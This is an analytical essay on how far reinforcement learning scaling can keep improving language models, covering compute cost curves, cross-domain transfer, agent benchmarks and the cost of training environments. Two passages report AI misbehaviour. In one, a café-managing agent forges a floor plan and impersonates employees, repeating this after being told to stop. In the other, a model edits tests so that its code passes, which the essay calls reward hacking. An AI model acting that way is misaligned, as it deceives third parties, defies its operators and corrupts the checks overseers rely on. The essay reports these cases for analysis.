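| 100 | 101 | 9.2 times |

Early on, a company could do ten times as much RL while raising its training bill by less than a tenth. Once RL costs as much as pre-training, the next tenfold increase multiplies the bill by 5.5, and later ones multiply it by almost ten. A chart from the launch of xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that the model had already reached the third row of the table. In the first version of his argument, *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord expected room for one more cheap tenfold increase after GPT-5. A month later, he allowed for either a tenfold or a hundredfold increase.

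If 80,000 Hours is right that RL is now more than half of training, RL has little room left to grow by taking a larger share, and can grow only about as fast as the companies' total computing power. If that grows fivefold a year, as Anthropic's spending on computing for research, training and internal use recently did, a tenfold increase in RL takes about 17 months. At threefold growth it takes just over two years. At 1.7-fold growth, the rate likely once AI can no longer take chips from other uses, it takes more than four years. In each case, under Ord's rule, the tenfold increase would improve the model as much as letting it think three times longer.

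That slows progress but does not halt it. In the middle of the o1 chart, a tenfold increase in RL still added about 17 percentage points, a substantial gain. Ord expects the slowdown to become noticeable mainly from 2027, so strong releases in 2026 do not contradict his forecast.

### A curve that researchers could test

The o1 and o3 charts contain few data points, and OpenAI disclosed almost nothing about the training behind them. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, ran the most thorough public experiment, with more than 400,000 GPU-hours of computing. A GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour. They trained mostly a small model, with 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems whose answers a program could check. They kept back 1,000 problems, and after every 100 training steps the model tried each of these 16 times.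 The share of correct answers, or pass rate, followed an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

- C is the computing power spent so far, and R(C) is the pass rate at that point.
- R₀ is the pass rate at the start.
- A is the ceiling, the pass rate that the model approaches however long training continues.
- C_mid is the computing power at which the model has made half of the possible gain.
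- B sets how steeply the curve climbs. A higher B means a more efficient run.

The longest run used a batch size (the amount of work the model does between adjustments) of 2,048. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and got A = 0.645, B = 1.70 and C_mid = 10,909. We can use these values to calculate how much of the possible gain a longer run should deliver. At 100,000 GPU-hours, C_mid / C is 0.109. Raising that to the power 1.70 gives 0.023, and 1 ÷ 1.023 is 0.98, so the run should deliver about 98% of the possible gain.

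| GPU-hours | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| 5,000 | 21% |
| 10,000 | 46% |
| 50,000 | 93% |
| 100,000 | 98% |
| 1,000,000 | Over 99.9% |

The researchers continued the run to 100,000 GPU-hours, and the results stayed close to the predicted curve. Nobody has tested the last row, which extends the prediction to 1,000,000. If it is right, going from 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours doubles the gain, while the next tenfold increase adds only about 2% of it. That 2% is less than 1.5 percentage points of pass rate, which is smaller than the two-point margin of error on the ceiling. On that prediction, a company would waste money by extending this particular run past 100,000 GPU-hours.

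A developer would do better to change the run, because the ceiling depends on how it trains the model. In one early version of the method, more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. The loss function, the formula that turns scores into changes in the parameters, also made a large difference. Letting the model write up to about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but raised the ceiling from 0.61 to 0.645. A much larger model reached a ceiling of 0.71 and overtook the small one with a sixth of the RL computing power.

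Other choices, such as how to average the loss over attempts, how to normalise the scores and whether to penalise long answers, mostly affected how fast the model approached the ceiling. The division between choices that affect the ceiling and choices that affect speed is not clean, though. Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and then reversed them one at a time, and the ceiling barely moved in any of these tests. Going back to an older loss function, for example, lowered B from 2.01 to 1.77 but left the ceiling about the same. Good choices seem to compensate for one another, so the result can't be attributed entirely to any one of them.

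Small experiments can also mislead. Runs with small batches looked better at first but finished lower. The forecast also depends on the choice of curve. A power law, the usual formula for pre-training, fitted to the same 50,000 GPU-hours predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem.

These results support the argument from money and talent more than Ord's do. Extra computing power ran into a ceiling, and research then raised that ceiling. Someone noticed a problem with the arithmetic, and fixing it took hardly any additional computing power. But the whole experiment was tiny by commercial standards. xAI trained Grok 4 on 200,000 chips, which get through 100,000 GPU-hours in half an hour. The test problems also came from the same collection as the training problems, so the curve doesn't measure how far the skill transfers to other work.

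### Later experiments

Studies published in 2026 have covered new settings but not bigger runs. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, used about 120,000 GPU-hours to work out how a developer should divide a fixed RL budget, defined as the number of problems per update times the attempts per problem times the number of updates. With 32 problems per update and about a million attempts in total, a developer could choose 8 attempts per problem and 4,096 updates, or 512 attempts per problem and 64 updates.

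The best number of attempts per problem rose with the budget. On easy problems, more attempts made the model more reliable at what it could already do. On hard problems, they made it more likely that the model would find a rare success. If a model solves a problem once in 200 tries, 16 attempts have an 8% chance of including a success, and 512 attempts have a 92% chance. But the benefit levelled off. On easy problems, 512 attempts remained the best choice even when the researchers tried 2,048. They attributed this to using a fixed model and a fixed set of problems. Past that point, a developer needs new problems, which it cannot get by adding chips.

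Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained agents on two video games, Starpilot and Craftax, without any language model (*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, 2026). The agents' average scores rose too unevenly to forecast, so the researchers compared agents' scores on the same game levels and gave each agent an Elo rating, as in chess. Ratings rose by 220 to 240 points for each tenfold increase in computing power. On the usual chess scale, the agent with more computing power would win about four comparisons in five. The researchers could also use small runs to predict the results of runs up to 100 times larger.

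A rating has no upper limit, whereas a pass rate on a fixed set of problems has to flatten eventually. Some of the flattening in RL curves may therefore come from using pass rates as the measure. That can't explain all of it, since ScaleRL's small model levelled off at 64.5%, far below a perfect score. Zheng and colleagues also warn against expecting a neat law in every environment. In Craftax, the best model size did not always grow with the budget.

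### Have better methods changed the returns?

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) is the most detailed reply to Ord. Its first objection is that he estimated slopes from a few points on charts with no numbers on the horizontal axis. The labelled version of the o1 charts supplies those numbers, but there are still very few points.

The second, more serious complaint is that the o1 and o3 curves may reflect wasteful early methods, since OpenAI had little reason to use RL efficiently while it was a tiny part of the training bill. Epoch AI points to the ScaleRL experiments, in which the new recipe climbed more than twice as steeply as GRPO, the method behind DeepSeek's R1. If OpenAI had also doubled its slope, going from 20% to 80% on AIME would take 100 times more RL compute, the same increase as for inference, instead of 10,000 times more. Ord's estimate of the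 increase needed for a step the size of GPT-3 to GPT-4 would fall from a millionfold to a thousandfold.

No public evidence shows that this has happened at a large company. The ScaleRL comparison used far less computing power than o1, as Epoch AI acknowledges, and the GRPO run became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, which makes the other method look better by comparison. Much of the work since o3 has gone into applying RL to new kinds of tasks, so companies may not have tried to improve the slope on mathematics. The reply shows that the figure of 10,000 is not fixed, but Epoch AI has no measured figure to replace it.

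### Better odds or new abilities?

Ord's exchange rate between RL and longer thinking does not apply to some tasks, because longer thinking cannot match the score that RL achieves. Epoch AI says that RL has made models capable of tasks they could not do before with any amount of inference, including many of those set by METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI can complete. On this view, extra thinking stops helping at some point, and the main purpose of RL is to raise that point.

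Ord compares Claude Sonnet 3.6 with Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model that Anthropic probably built from it. He finds that RL improved performance modestly when answers were the same length. The larger gain came from enabling the model to make good use of about 30 times more tokens. Ord and his critics therefore agree that RL lets models benefit from longer thinking, but they disagree about how much the recurring cost of that thinking matters.

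Researchers can test whether RL adds new abilities by giving a model many tries at each problem. Pass@1 is the chance of success on one try, and pass@1024 is the chance of at least one success in 1,024 tries. RL can raise one while lowering the other. Suppose a model solves one problem half the time and another 1% of the time. Averaged over both problems, its pass@1 is 25.5% and its pass@1024 is almost 100%. If RL raises the success rate on the first problem to 90% and lowers it on the second to zero, pass@1 rises to 45%, which makes the model more useful to people who ask only once, but pass@1024 falls to 50% because the model can no longer solve the second problem.

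Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found both patterns. In mathematics, RL usually raised pass@1 and lowered pass@1024. On BoxNet, a puzzle that the original model rarely solved, RL on mathematics raised pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. The researchers also sorted solutions by strategy. After RL, the average number of strategies the model used per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of its answers used a strategy that did not appear in 16 answers from the original model.

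This does not prove that RL invented those strategies, because the original model might have produced them on its hundredth try. Either way, raising a success rate from one in a thousand to one in ten is worth a great deal to a company, particularly on tasks where nobody can check a thousand answers to find the good one. But RL seems to work best when pre-training has already given the model some chance of finding the right approach, so a company cannot simply move its whole budget from pre-training to RL.

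### The cost of longer answers

If most of the benefit of RL comes from longer thinking, users have to pay for it every time they use the model. But Epoch AI estimates that the price of any given level of capability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 a year. To score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Each token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year. At the fastest rate in Epoch AI's range, a task that costs $50,000 today would cost $500 in two years.

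Some of that fall in prices may be an illusion, because small models trained to imitate large ones do unusually well on benchmarks and tend to be more brittle elsewhere. Falling prices also help people who wait, but a company that wants next year's best performance this year still pays the full price, which is the situation Ord describes.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that using more tokens is not always a problem. Suppose a model spends $5 on a task for which a person would charge $100, and its successor spends $50 on a task for which a person would charge $1,000. The cost has grown tenfold, but it is still 5% of what a person would charge, and this can happen again with a task ten times larger. It is more worrying if models can do larger tasks only by spending a growing share of the human price, because that gain runs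 out when AI becomes as expensive as people.

According to the Redwood Research post, most progress in 2025 was probably of the sustainable kind, with a few exceptions such as the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The post's charts use invented data to illustrate the idea, so this is a hypothesis and a good way to frame the question. Testing it requires data on how the cost of AI and the cost of people grow as tasks get longer.

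METR has proposed a measure that would help, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*. The "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an AI agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent is cheaper below that budget, and the person is cheaper above it. If RL mostly extends the range of work that models do cheaply, the expenditure horizon should rise with each generation of models. If the gains come from heavy spending on each answer, the time horizon could keep growing while the expenditure horizon stayed the same.

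### Missing curves for 2026

In this dispute, the latest public training curves from leading companies are for o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025. Companies keep later curves confidential. A model released in 2026 could be better because of more RL, more pre-training, improved RL methods, new training tasks or longer thinking, and benchmark scores alone are not enough to separate these causes.

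A useful test would give copies of one pre-trained model different amounts of RL and compare them with the same number of tokens per answer. The companies almost certainly run such tests to plan their spending. Without the results, outsiders have only a wide range of estimates for how much more RL a given gain needs. If RL computing power grows fivefold a year, a gain that needs 100 times more RL takes just under three years, and one that needs 10,000 times more takes almost six.

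## Does training on checkable tasks improve other work?

In published experiments, reinforcement learning on mathematics usually makes a model better at code too. It improves conversation less, and it can make a model worse at questions about law, finance or medicine. Agents trained in one simulated environment often improve little in others. These experiments used small models. AI companies have not published comparable results for their largest models, so outsiders have to infer the effects on those from tests of finished products.

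### Mathematics, code and conversation

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) report the most encouraging result in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* They used RL on mathematics problems alone to train Qwen3-14B-Base, a pre-trained model with 14 billion parameters. Its score on MATH500, a set of competition problems, rose from 60.4% to 87.8%. Its scores also rose from 42.6% to 57.7% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 29.7% to 40.6% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. Even on four tests that need little reasoning, such as following instructions, its average rose from 45.7% to 53.2%. When the researchers instead trained the same base model to imitate a larger model's worked solutions, its mathematics improved but its average on those four tests fell to 29% or lower.

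Some of these gains may overstate what the models learned from mathematics. On a planning test, the original model scored 10.7%, and all three versions trained on mathematics, including the two imitators, scored between 65% and 70%. Mathematics problems are unlikely to have taught three differently trained models the same planning skill. More probably, the original model could already plan but often failed to give a usable answer, and any practice at answering questions fixed that.

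Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, varied the training problems and the scoring method separately. They trained copies of a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 5,000 prompts each. No program can check whether a conversational answer is good, so they scored those answers with a reward model, a separate model trained on human preferences. The table shows some of the results in per cent. The conversation column gives the share of answers that a judge model preferred to a reference model's, adjusted for length.

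| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Code (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| RLVR on mathematics | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| RLVR on questions from many subjects | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 |
| RL on conversation, with a reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

RL on mathematics raised code scores by 24 points, although the training problems contained almost no programming. It also raised conversation scores, but by less than half as much as training on conversation directly. More checkable data did not help with conversation. Another model built from the same base, trained on 46 times as many prompts from many subjects, scored 30.3% there.

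Surprisingly, the bottom row of the table shows that RL on conversation improved mathematics and code about as much as RL on mathematics did, even though the reward model was never given a correct answer. A few thousand chat prompts cannot have taught the model much mathematics, so RL probably made it more reliable at mathematics it could already do. The result also suggests that developers can train on work that no program can check, if they have a good reward model. But a reward model scores answers by whether people would like them, which can't show whether a shop manager's decision will work out in a year.

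Transfer looks worse in subjects further from mathematics. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 publicly available RL-trained models with the models they came from. On average, scores rose by 2.87 percentage points in the domains each model had trained on and fell by 3.19 points elsewhere. Results varied widely between models. Twelve of the 18 got worse outside their training domains, and only ten got better within them, so poor training may explain part of the result.

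They therefore ran their own experiment on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, training it each time on 40,000 problems from a single domain. RL on mathematics also improved code, but it lowered scores on a group of tests covering law, finance and medicine. The difference between trained and untrained domains grew during training, then levelled off. But when Hu and colleagues repeated the mathematics training on a 3-billion-parameter model from another family, that model gained 6.5 points on mathematics and 1.4 points elsewhere.

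Different starting points probably explain much of the disagreement with Huan and colleagues. Their model came straight from pre-training, so it could still make easy gains by learning to answer questions properly. The 1.5-billion-parameter model had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek's R1, so most of those gains were gone. Commercial models are also past the pre-training stage, so the less encouraging experiment is more relevant to them, even though its model was tiny.

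### Agents in unfamiliar environments

Most jobs, unlike answering a question, involve a series of actions, each of which depends on what happened before. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained agents in one of five text environments (an online shop, a search tool, household chores, a crafting game and a grid world) and tested them in the other four. With a 7-billion-parameter model, scores rose by an average of 41 points in the training environment and 3.4 points in the others. For example, RL on household chores raised the score on chores from 26.6 to 92.0, but the average gain elsewhere was 3.1 points.

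Agents transferred skills best between similar environments. Training on the search tool raised an agent's score by 18 points in the online shop, which also requires writing good searches and picking out relevant results. Training in the grid world lowered an agent's score in the same shop from 28.6 to 10.3. The grid world lists the valid actions at every step, and the agent had come to depend on the list.

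*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Meta, found more consistent losses. Training a version of Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, with RL on household chores raised its success rate on chores from 21.9% to 82.5%. On other tasks, its success rate fell from 38.3% to 30.5% in an online shop, from 14.1% to 9.8% on a box-pushing puzzle, and from 18.0% to 10.0% in a simulated science laboratory, even though the laboratory tasks resembled the chores. The paper also points out that much of the reported evidence that RL generalises concerns new tasks in a familiar domain, such as moving from one shopping website to another.

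They also found a partial remedy. During training, they added irrelevant details to what the agent read, such as the colour of a wall, so that it had to learn to pick out what mattered. For the agent trained in the shop, the average success rate in the other three environments was 18.0% before RL, 13.3% after ordinary RL and 17.7% after RL with the extra details. The details prevented almost all of the loss but didn't raise the success rate above its starting level, and they helped the agent trained on chores much less. This gives some support to the argument that money and talent can keep progress going, since researchers fixed part of a generalisation failure without much more computing power. However, preventing a loss is probably easier than making skills carry over to other tasks.

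Amodei expects RL to generalise once the training tasks are varied enough, as pre-training did. Xi and colleagues trained some agents in two environments and found the same mixed pattern in the remaining three. An environment that hurt performance when used alone still hurt it when paired with another. *REASONING GYM* (2025), which presents a large collection of automatically generated puzzles, has a more hopeful result. RL on games improved algebra scores by 21.8%, although the model remained poor at the games. These experiments barely test Amodei's claim. A proper test would need hundreds of environments and a much larger model.

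### What the original model could already do

If RL mainly makes existing abilities more reliable, how much it can help with tasks outside the training depends heavily on pre-training. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the best-known case for this view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. As in the mathematics tests by Cheng, Huang and colleagues, RL improved results when models had one try at each problem, but the original models did better with many tries. On the Minerva problem set, a 32-billion-parameter original model solved about 9% more problems than its RL-trained version when each had 128 tries.

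The original model could have reached some of those answers by luck, so the researchers read its reasoning on 25 primary-school mathematics problems that it solved less than 5% of the time. For 24 of them, it had produced at least one correct line of reasoning.

Later work disputes the conclusion that RL adds nothing new. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems during training. Some that the original model had failed in all 256 tries became solvable, but others it had solved no longer were, so the total number of solvable problems didn't reveal the gains. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RL can combine simple skills into solutions the original model lacked. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), scores rose whether the model had one try or 256. But a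 teacher guided the model on problems near or beyond its limits, so the new knowledge may have come from the teacher rather than from RL.

Part of the dispute is about measurement. If the original model solves a problem once in every 1,000 tries on average, the chance that it fails 256 times in a row is 0.999²⁵⁶, or about 77%. A researcher who stops at 256 tries would therefore usually record the problem as beyond the model and count any success after training as a new ability. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines a new ability more strictly, as solving a problem that the original model could not solve with unlimited tries. This is clear in theory, but nobody can run unlimited tries. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), how much the original model limits RL depends on that model, the task and the length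 of training.

RL on mathematics may also teach a model general habits, such as checking a result or trying another approach after a failure. These habits would help wherever pre-training has already supplied the relevant knowledge. That would explain why training on mathematics improved coding as much as training on conversation did in the experiment by Yin and colleagues. The habits would help less with work that people rarely write down in detail, such as a shop manager's daily decisions.

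### Tests on messier work

The models people use are far larger than those in the experiments, and their developers train them on many kinds of tasks. Wiblin collected tests of how well these models do on work that is less and less like a math problem. The table gives his figures from early July 2026.

| Test | Work | Earlier result | Result by July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Separate computer-based tasks from 44 professions | The best models beat human experts about 40% of the time (September 2025) | Graders preferred the human answer to that of Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, less than 5% of the time |
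| Vending-Bench 2 | A simulated vending-machine business with $500 to start | About $1,000 at the end (a year earlier) | About $10,000 |
| AI Village | Real projects, such as raising money for charity | Models lost track of what they were doing | Over the whole project, $2,000 for charity, 23 people at an event and 98 newsletter subscribers |
| Andon Labs' shop in San Francisco | A real business | n/a | Bank balance down from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months |
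| Andon Labs' café in Stockholm | A real business | n/a | Bank balance down from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months |
| AA-Briefcase | A month of work in fields such as product management | n/a | Claude Fable 5 completed everything in about 3% of tasks |

People with at least 14 years' experience wrote the GDPval tasks for OpenAI. Human graders marked the answers in September 2025, but AI graders mark the newer models' answers and may be biased towards answers from other AI models. Wiblin replies that AI graders still preferred the human answers less than a year ago, so the models must have improved a good deal. The more serious limitation is that each task comes with clear instructions, while in a real job an employee often has to work out what the task is.

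Vending-Bench 2 tests how well models run a whole business, though only in simulation. Its creators think a good human player could make more than $60,000. The best strategy is to bargain suppliers' prices down to almost nothing and sell only items with very high margins. Models rarely step back from daily operations to work this out. Some recent models have also earned less because their developers trained them to avoid ruthless business tactics, so a lower score does not always mean a less capable model.

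In the AI Village, models work alone or together on real-world projects. They used to need constant human help, and Wiblin says they now spend too much time planning and too little carrying out the plan.

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, goes furthest by letting them manage real businesses, including a café. The café's agent, Mona, has hired two baristas, manages them through Slack messages, and found suppliers for electricity and broadband. It has also missed deadlines for food orders and bought 120 eggs, although the café has no way to cook them. It submitted a made-up floor plan to get an outdoor seating permit. It impersonated an employee to apply for an alcohol licence, and when Andon Labs told it to stop, it tried again under another employee's name.

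Luna, the agent that runs the shop, handles most daily operations fairly well but does almost no long-term planning. The losses are weak evidence of bad management, because many cafés run by people also fail and the shop spent most of its money on San Francisco rent. Both businesses stay open, but their managers make mistakes that a competent person would not, and these facts are better evidence of the managers' ability than the losses are.

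AA-Briefcase gives models thousands of disorganised files and conflicting demands from colleagues. The score of 3% is low partly because it counts only tasks in which the model met every requirement. Suppose each task has 20 separate requirements. A model that meets each one 84% of the time will meet all 20 in about 3% of tasks (0.84²⁰). At 95% per requirement, it would meet all 20 in about 36%. A jump in this score could therefore come from steady improvement on individual requirements, without any breakthrough in generalisation.

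### Is the gap closing?

Everyone agrees that models are worse at messy work than at well-defined tasks, and these results show them improving at both. But the results can't show which kind of work is improving faster, because the tests use measures that can't be converted into one another, such as the percentage of answers preferred, a bank balance and the number of newsletter subscribers.

Even on one test, the answer can depend on how the gap between models and people is measured. On Vending-Bench 2, models' earnings rose from about $1,000 to $10,000, compared with $60,000 for a good human player. The shortfall shrank from $59,000 to $50,000, or only 15%. Measured as a ratio, the human player went from earning 60 times as much as the models to six times as much, which looks like rapid catching up. Both measures are correct, but neither shows how many more years of progress the remaining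 gap represents.

The comparisons over time are also unreliable. GDPval has changed its graders, and the AI Village has changed its models, projects and technical set-up. AA-Briefcase had only just launched in July. Andon Labs has run one café and one shop, once each, without a human manager who started with the same money in the same place for comparison.

A better test would use pairs of tasks. One version of a software job might come with full instructions and automatic tests, and the other as a series of vague emails from a client who changes their mind. Researchers would measure the length of each version by how long people take to finish it, then give both versions to several generations of models under fixed rules. If the longest job that models could finish grew faster for the vague versions than for the clear ones, the gap between them would be closing. Wiblin suggests a simpler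 sign to watch for, an AI-run shop that makes a profit in competition with human managers.

### Two meanings of generalisation

Sutskever thinks that models generalise far worse than people and that more scaling will not be enough to fix this. According to Transformer, he calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and says it is now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers".

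Transformer uses driving to illustrate the difference between people and machines. Its writer needed 50 supervised hours to qualify for a licence in Florida, while the system in Waymo's driverless cars has driven more than 200 million real miles and billions of simulated ones. At an average of 30 miles an hour, 50 hours is 1,500 miles, so Waymo's system has driven more than 130,000 times as far on real roads alone. The comparison is a little unfair, because a teenage learner has already spent years seeing, moving and watching other people drive. But the ability to carry earlier learning over to a new skill is the difference at issue. The Waymo system's much greater driving experience does not enable it to write an article.

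Shunyu Yao, an AI researcher, appears to take the opposite view in his essay *The Second Half*, where he writes that "RL finally generalizes". His evidence is that a single recipe, based on language and reasoning, now works for software engineering, creative writing, olympiad mathematics, operating a computer and answering long questions. Earlier RL systems for games such as Go had to learn each game from scratch. A language model can use what it learned in pre-training to make a reasonable first attempt at almost any task that can be described in words, which gives RL some successes to reinforce.

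Yao and Sutskever are mostly talking about different things. Yao shows that one training method works on many tasks when developers apply it to them. Sutskever complains that a model gets too little from that training when it meets something new. The results from Xi and colleagues are consistent with both claims. The same method produced large gains in all five environments, but the skills agents learned in one hardly helped in the others.

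The argument from money and talent is compatible with either view. If Yao is right, developers can keep making progress by applying the recipe to more tasks, as long as they can pay for the training. If Sutskever is right, they will have to spend more of their money on research, and progress will be much harder to predict because it will depend on new discoveries.

Wiblin takes neither side, because outsiders do not know how large the spillover from checkable tasks is.

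### Transfer or direct training?

When a new model does better at a task, its developer may have trained it on similar tasks. If a company's new model is much better at preparing insurance claims, practice at code may have made it more careful with any long document. But the company may also have paid insurance experts to write thousands of practice claims, or used a larger pre-trained model that knows more about insurance. Each of these would raise the model's score on a test of insurance claims, so a higher score alone doesn't show that practice at code helped.

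To tell whether training in one domain improved a model's work in another, researchers need to know what the model trained on. In the experiments on small models, they choose the training data and can leave out the test domain. AI companies keep their training data secret and train on many domains at once. Hu and colleagues found that the mixture of domains made transfer hard to isolate even among public models with known training data, so they ran their own single-domain experiment.

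Keeping test questions secret stops a developer from training on those exact questions, but not from training on similar ones. GDPval, for instance, covers 44 known professions, and a company can commission practice tasks in all of them without seeing the test questions. That would be a legitimate and sensible way to make a useful product. But the rise in GDPval scores would then be weak evidence of how well the model would do in a profession outside those 44.

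Outsiders can get some evidence from where models improve fastest. According to Wiblin, the best single predictor is how much feedback the work provides, and companies usually make large gains when they concentrate on a narrow skill. Coding has plenty of feedback and has been their top priority, while long-term business strategy has had little feedback and been a low priority. A good deal of direct training would produce this pattern, with or without weak transfer to other work, whereas strong transfer should have spread the gains more evenly.

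Outsiders could look for gains in work that no company has a commercial reason to train on, such as an invented board game with unusual rules or the records of an obscure historical trade. If scores on such tasks rose along with coding scores over several generations of models, direct training would be an unlikely cause, but better pre-training could still explain the gains. The companies could separate these causes by leaving one domain out of RL and testing the model on it before and after RL. They may already have done so, but they have a commercial reason to keep the results private, because competitors could use them to learn which training is worth paying for.

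## Can money buy training for each kind of work instead?

If training on code does little to improve a model's accounting, an AI company can pay to train it on accounting too. Making a model good at many kinds of work by training it on each is called coverage. At reported prices, a large AI company could afford this for most common office tasks. The cost rises steeply for work that differs between workplaces, and for some work no amount of money will produce suitable training.

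### How developers build an environment

Each task in an RL environment consists of an instruction and a grader, the program or model that scores the result. Barber and Denain, who questioned 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI, describe one environment that is a working copy of Excel. In one task, the model has to summarise raw sales data as a table of revenue by region, and the grader compares that table with a correct one. One copy of Excel can support hundreds of such tasks.

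Developers can make coding tasks almost automatically, because software projects keep a record of every change and its tests. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, Kourabi and Patel (2026; Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis, not the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel) describe a public collection of such tasks called SWE-rebench. Its makers started with 450,000 proposed changes to GitHub projects and kept those that engineers had accepted and that included tests. A language model worked out how to install each project, and a program ran the tests before and after the change. A task qualified only if some tests failed before the change, all of those passed afterwards, and nothing else broke. That left 21,336 tasks, under 5% of the original changes.

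Most office work has no such tests. According to ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier*, a supplier might build a copy of PowerPoint to train a model to make good slides, and hire management consultants and designers to write a rubric, a list of criteria for scoring each deck.

Buyers want tasks on which the model succeeds at least 2–3% of the time, and they may discard a task once the model succeeds about 70% of the time. They can still use the copy of PowerPoint, but they need harder tasks for it.

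Graders also need a lot of checking, because models find ways to score well without doing the work, known as reward hacking. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and AJ, 2025) reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes edited the tests instead of fixing its code. Several people told Barber and Denain that resistance to reward hacking was the most important sign of quality, and that achieving it took many rounds of correction.

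### Suppliers, prices and spending

By January 2026, more than 35 young companies, most with fewer than 20 employees, were selling environments. They compete with larger firms such as Surge and Mercor, which recruit doctors, lawyers and other experts to write examples and rubrics. Mercor bought the environment builder Deeptune in July, according to Riley (2026), in *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*. AI companies also build their own environments, which avoids paying a supplier's profit margin and keeps their training plans secret.

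Chinese AI companies also pay for recordings of people at work, at prices reported in Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026).

| Item | Reported price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of a website | About $20,000 | Kourabi and Patel |
| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 | Barber and Denain |
| One task with its grader | Usually $200–2,000, rarely $20,000 | Barber and Denain |
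| Exclusive rights | 4–5 times the ordinary price | Barber and Denain |
| Recording of a user's actions | Up to 1,000–3,000 yuan (about $150–440) | Huxiu |
| Recording of a complete piece of work | Up to about 10,000 yuan (about $1,500) | Huxiu |

Reports of Anthropic's spending on environments disagree. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on them in the following year. *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an analysis by the investor Wing VC, puts Anthropic's actual spending in the tens of millions a year and expects it to grow three- to fivefold into 2026. Even fivefold growth from $90 million would reach only $450 million. But Wing VC counts only suppliers of coding and computer-use environments, which leaves out other fields and whatever Anthropic builds itself.

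OpenAI planned to spend about $1 billion on experts and environments in 2025, rising to $8 billion in 2030, according to the news site ForkLog. The 2025 figure was roughly a tenth of its research computing bill for that year. Mercor's accounts are firmer evidence that the market is large. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026) cites a financial document obtained by The Information, which shows that Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from model developers. About two-thirds of Mercor's revenue goes to the experts. Huxiu reports that Chinese developers have become more careful buyers, measuring how much each purchase improves a model and blacklisting suppliers whose data are messy.

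### A rough bill for coverage

OpenAI's GDPval test covers 44 professions with more than 1,000 tasks. Suppose each of 1,000 tasks represents a separate kind of work, or about 23 kinds per profession. Suppose also that each kind needs its own environment, which costs as much as a good copy of Slack, and an illustrative 500 practice tasks at $2,000 each.

The model must then practise, which takes computing power. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, assume 64 attempts per task, 500,000 tokens per attempt and a price of $15 per million tokens. That makes $480 per task, or $2,400 if the developer uses the task in five training runs. The price is what xAI charged its customers, so the company's own cost would be lower. For one kind of work, the bill is then:

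- Environment: $300,000
- Practice tasks: 500 × $2,000 = $1 million
- Computing power: 500 × $2,400 = $1.2 million
- Total: $2.5 million

The table extends this to more kinds of work. The figures of 1,000 professions and 20 local versions of each kind of work are illustrative. In the last column, each environment fully teaches ten related kinds of work as well as its own, so a company needs only one environment for every 11 kinds.

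| What the company covers | Kinds of work | Cost with no spillover | Cost if each environment also helps ten related kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval's 44 professions | 1,000 | $2.5 billion | $0.23 billion |
| 1,000 professions | 23,000 | $58 billion | $5.2 billion |
| 1,000 professions, with 20 local versions of each kind of work | 460,000 | $1,150 billion | $105 billion |

The training in the first row costs about a fifth of what Anthropic spends in a year on computing power for training, research and internal use, so a company could pay for it without solving the generalisation problem. Unless skills carry over from one kind of work to another, the training in the last row costs more than Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together will invest in 2026. Paying these amounts wouldn't guarantee success, since 500 tasks may be too few for some kinds of work.

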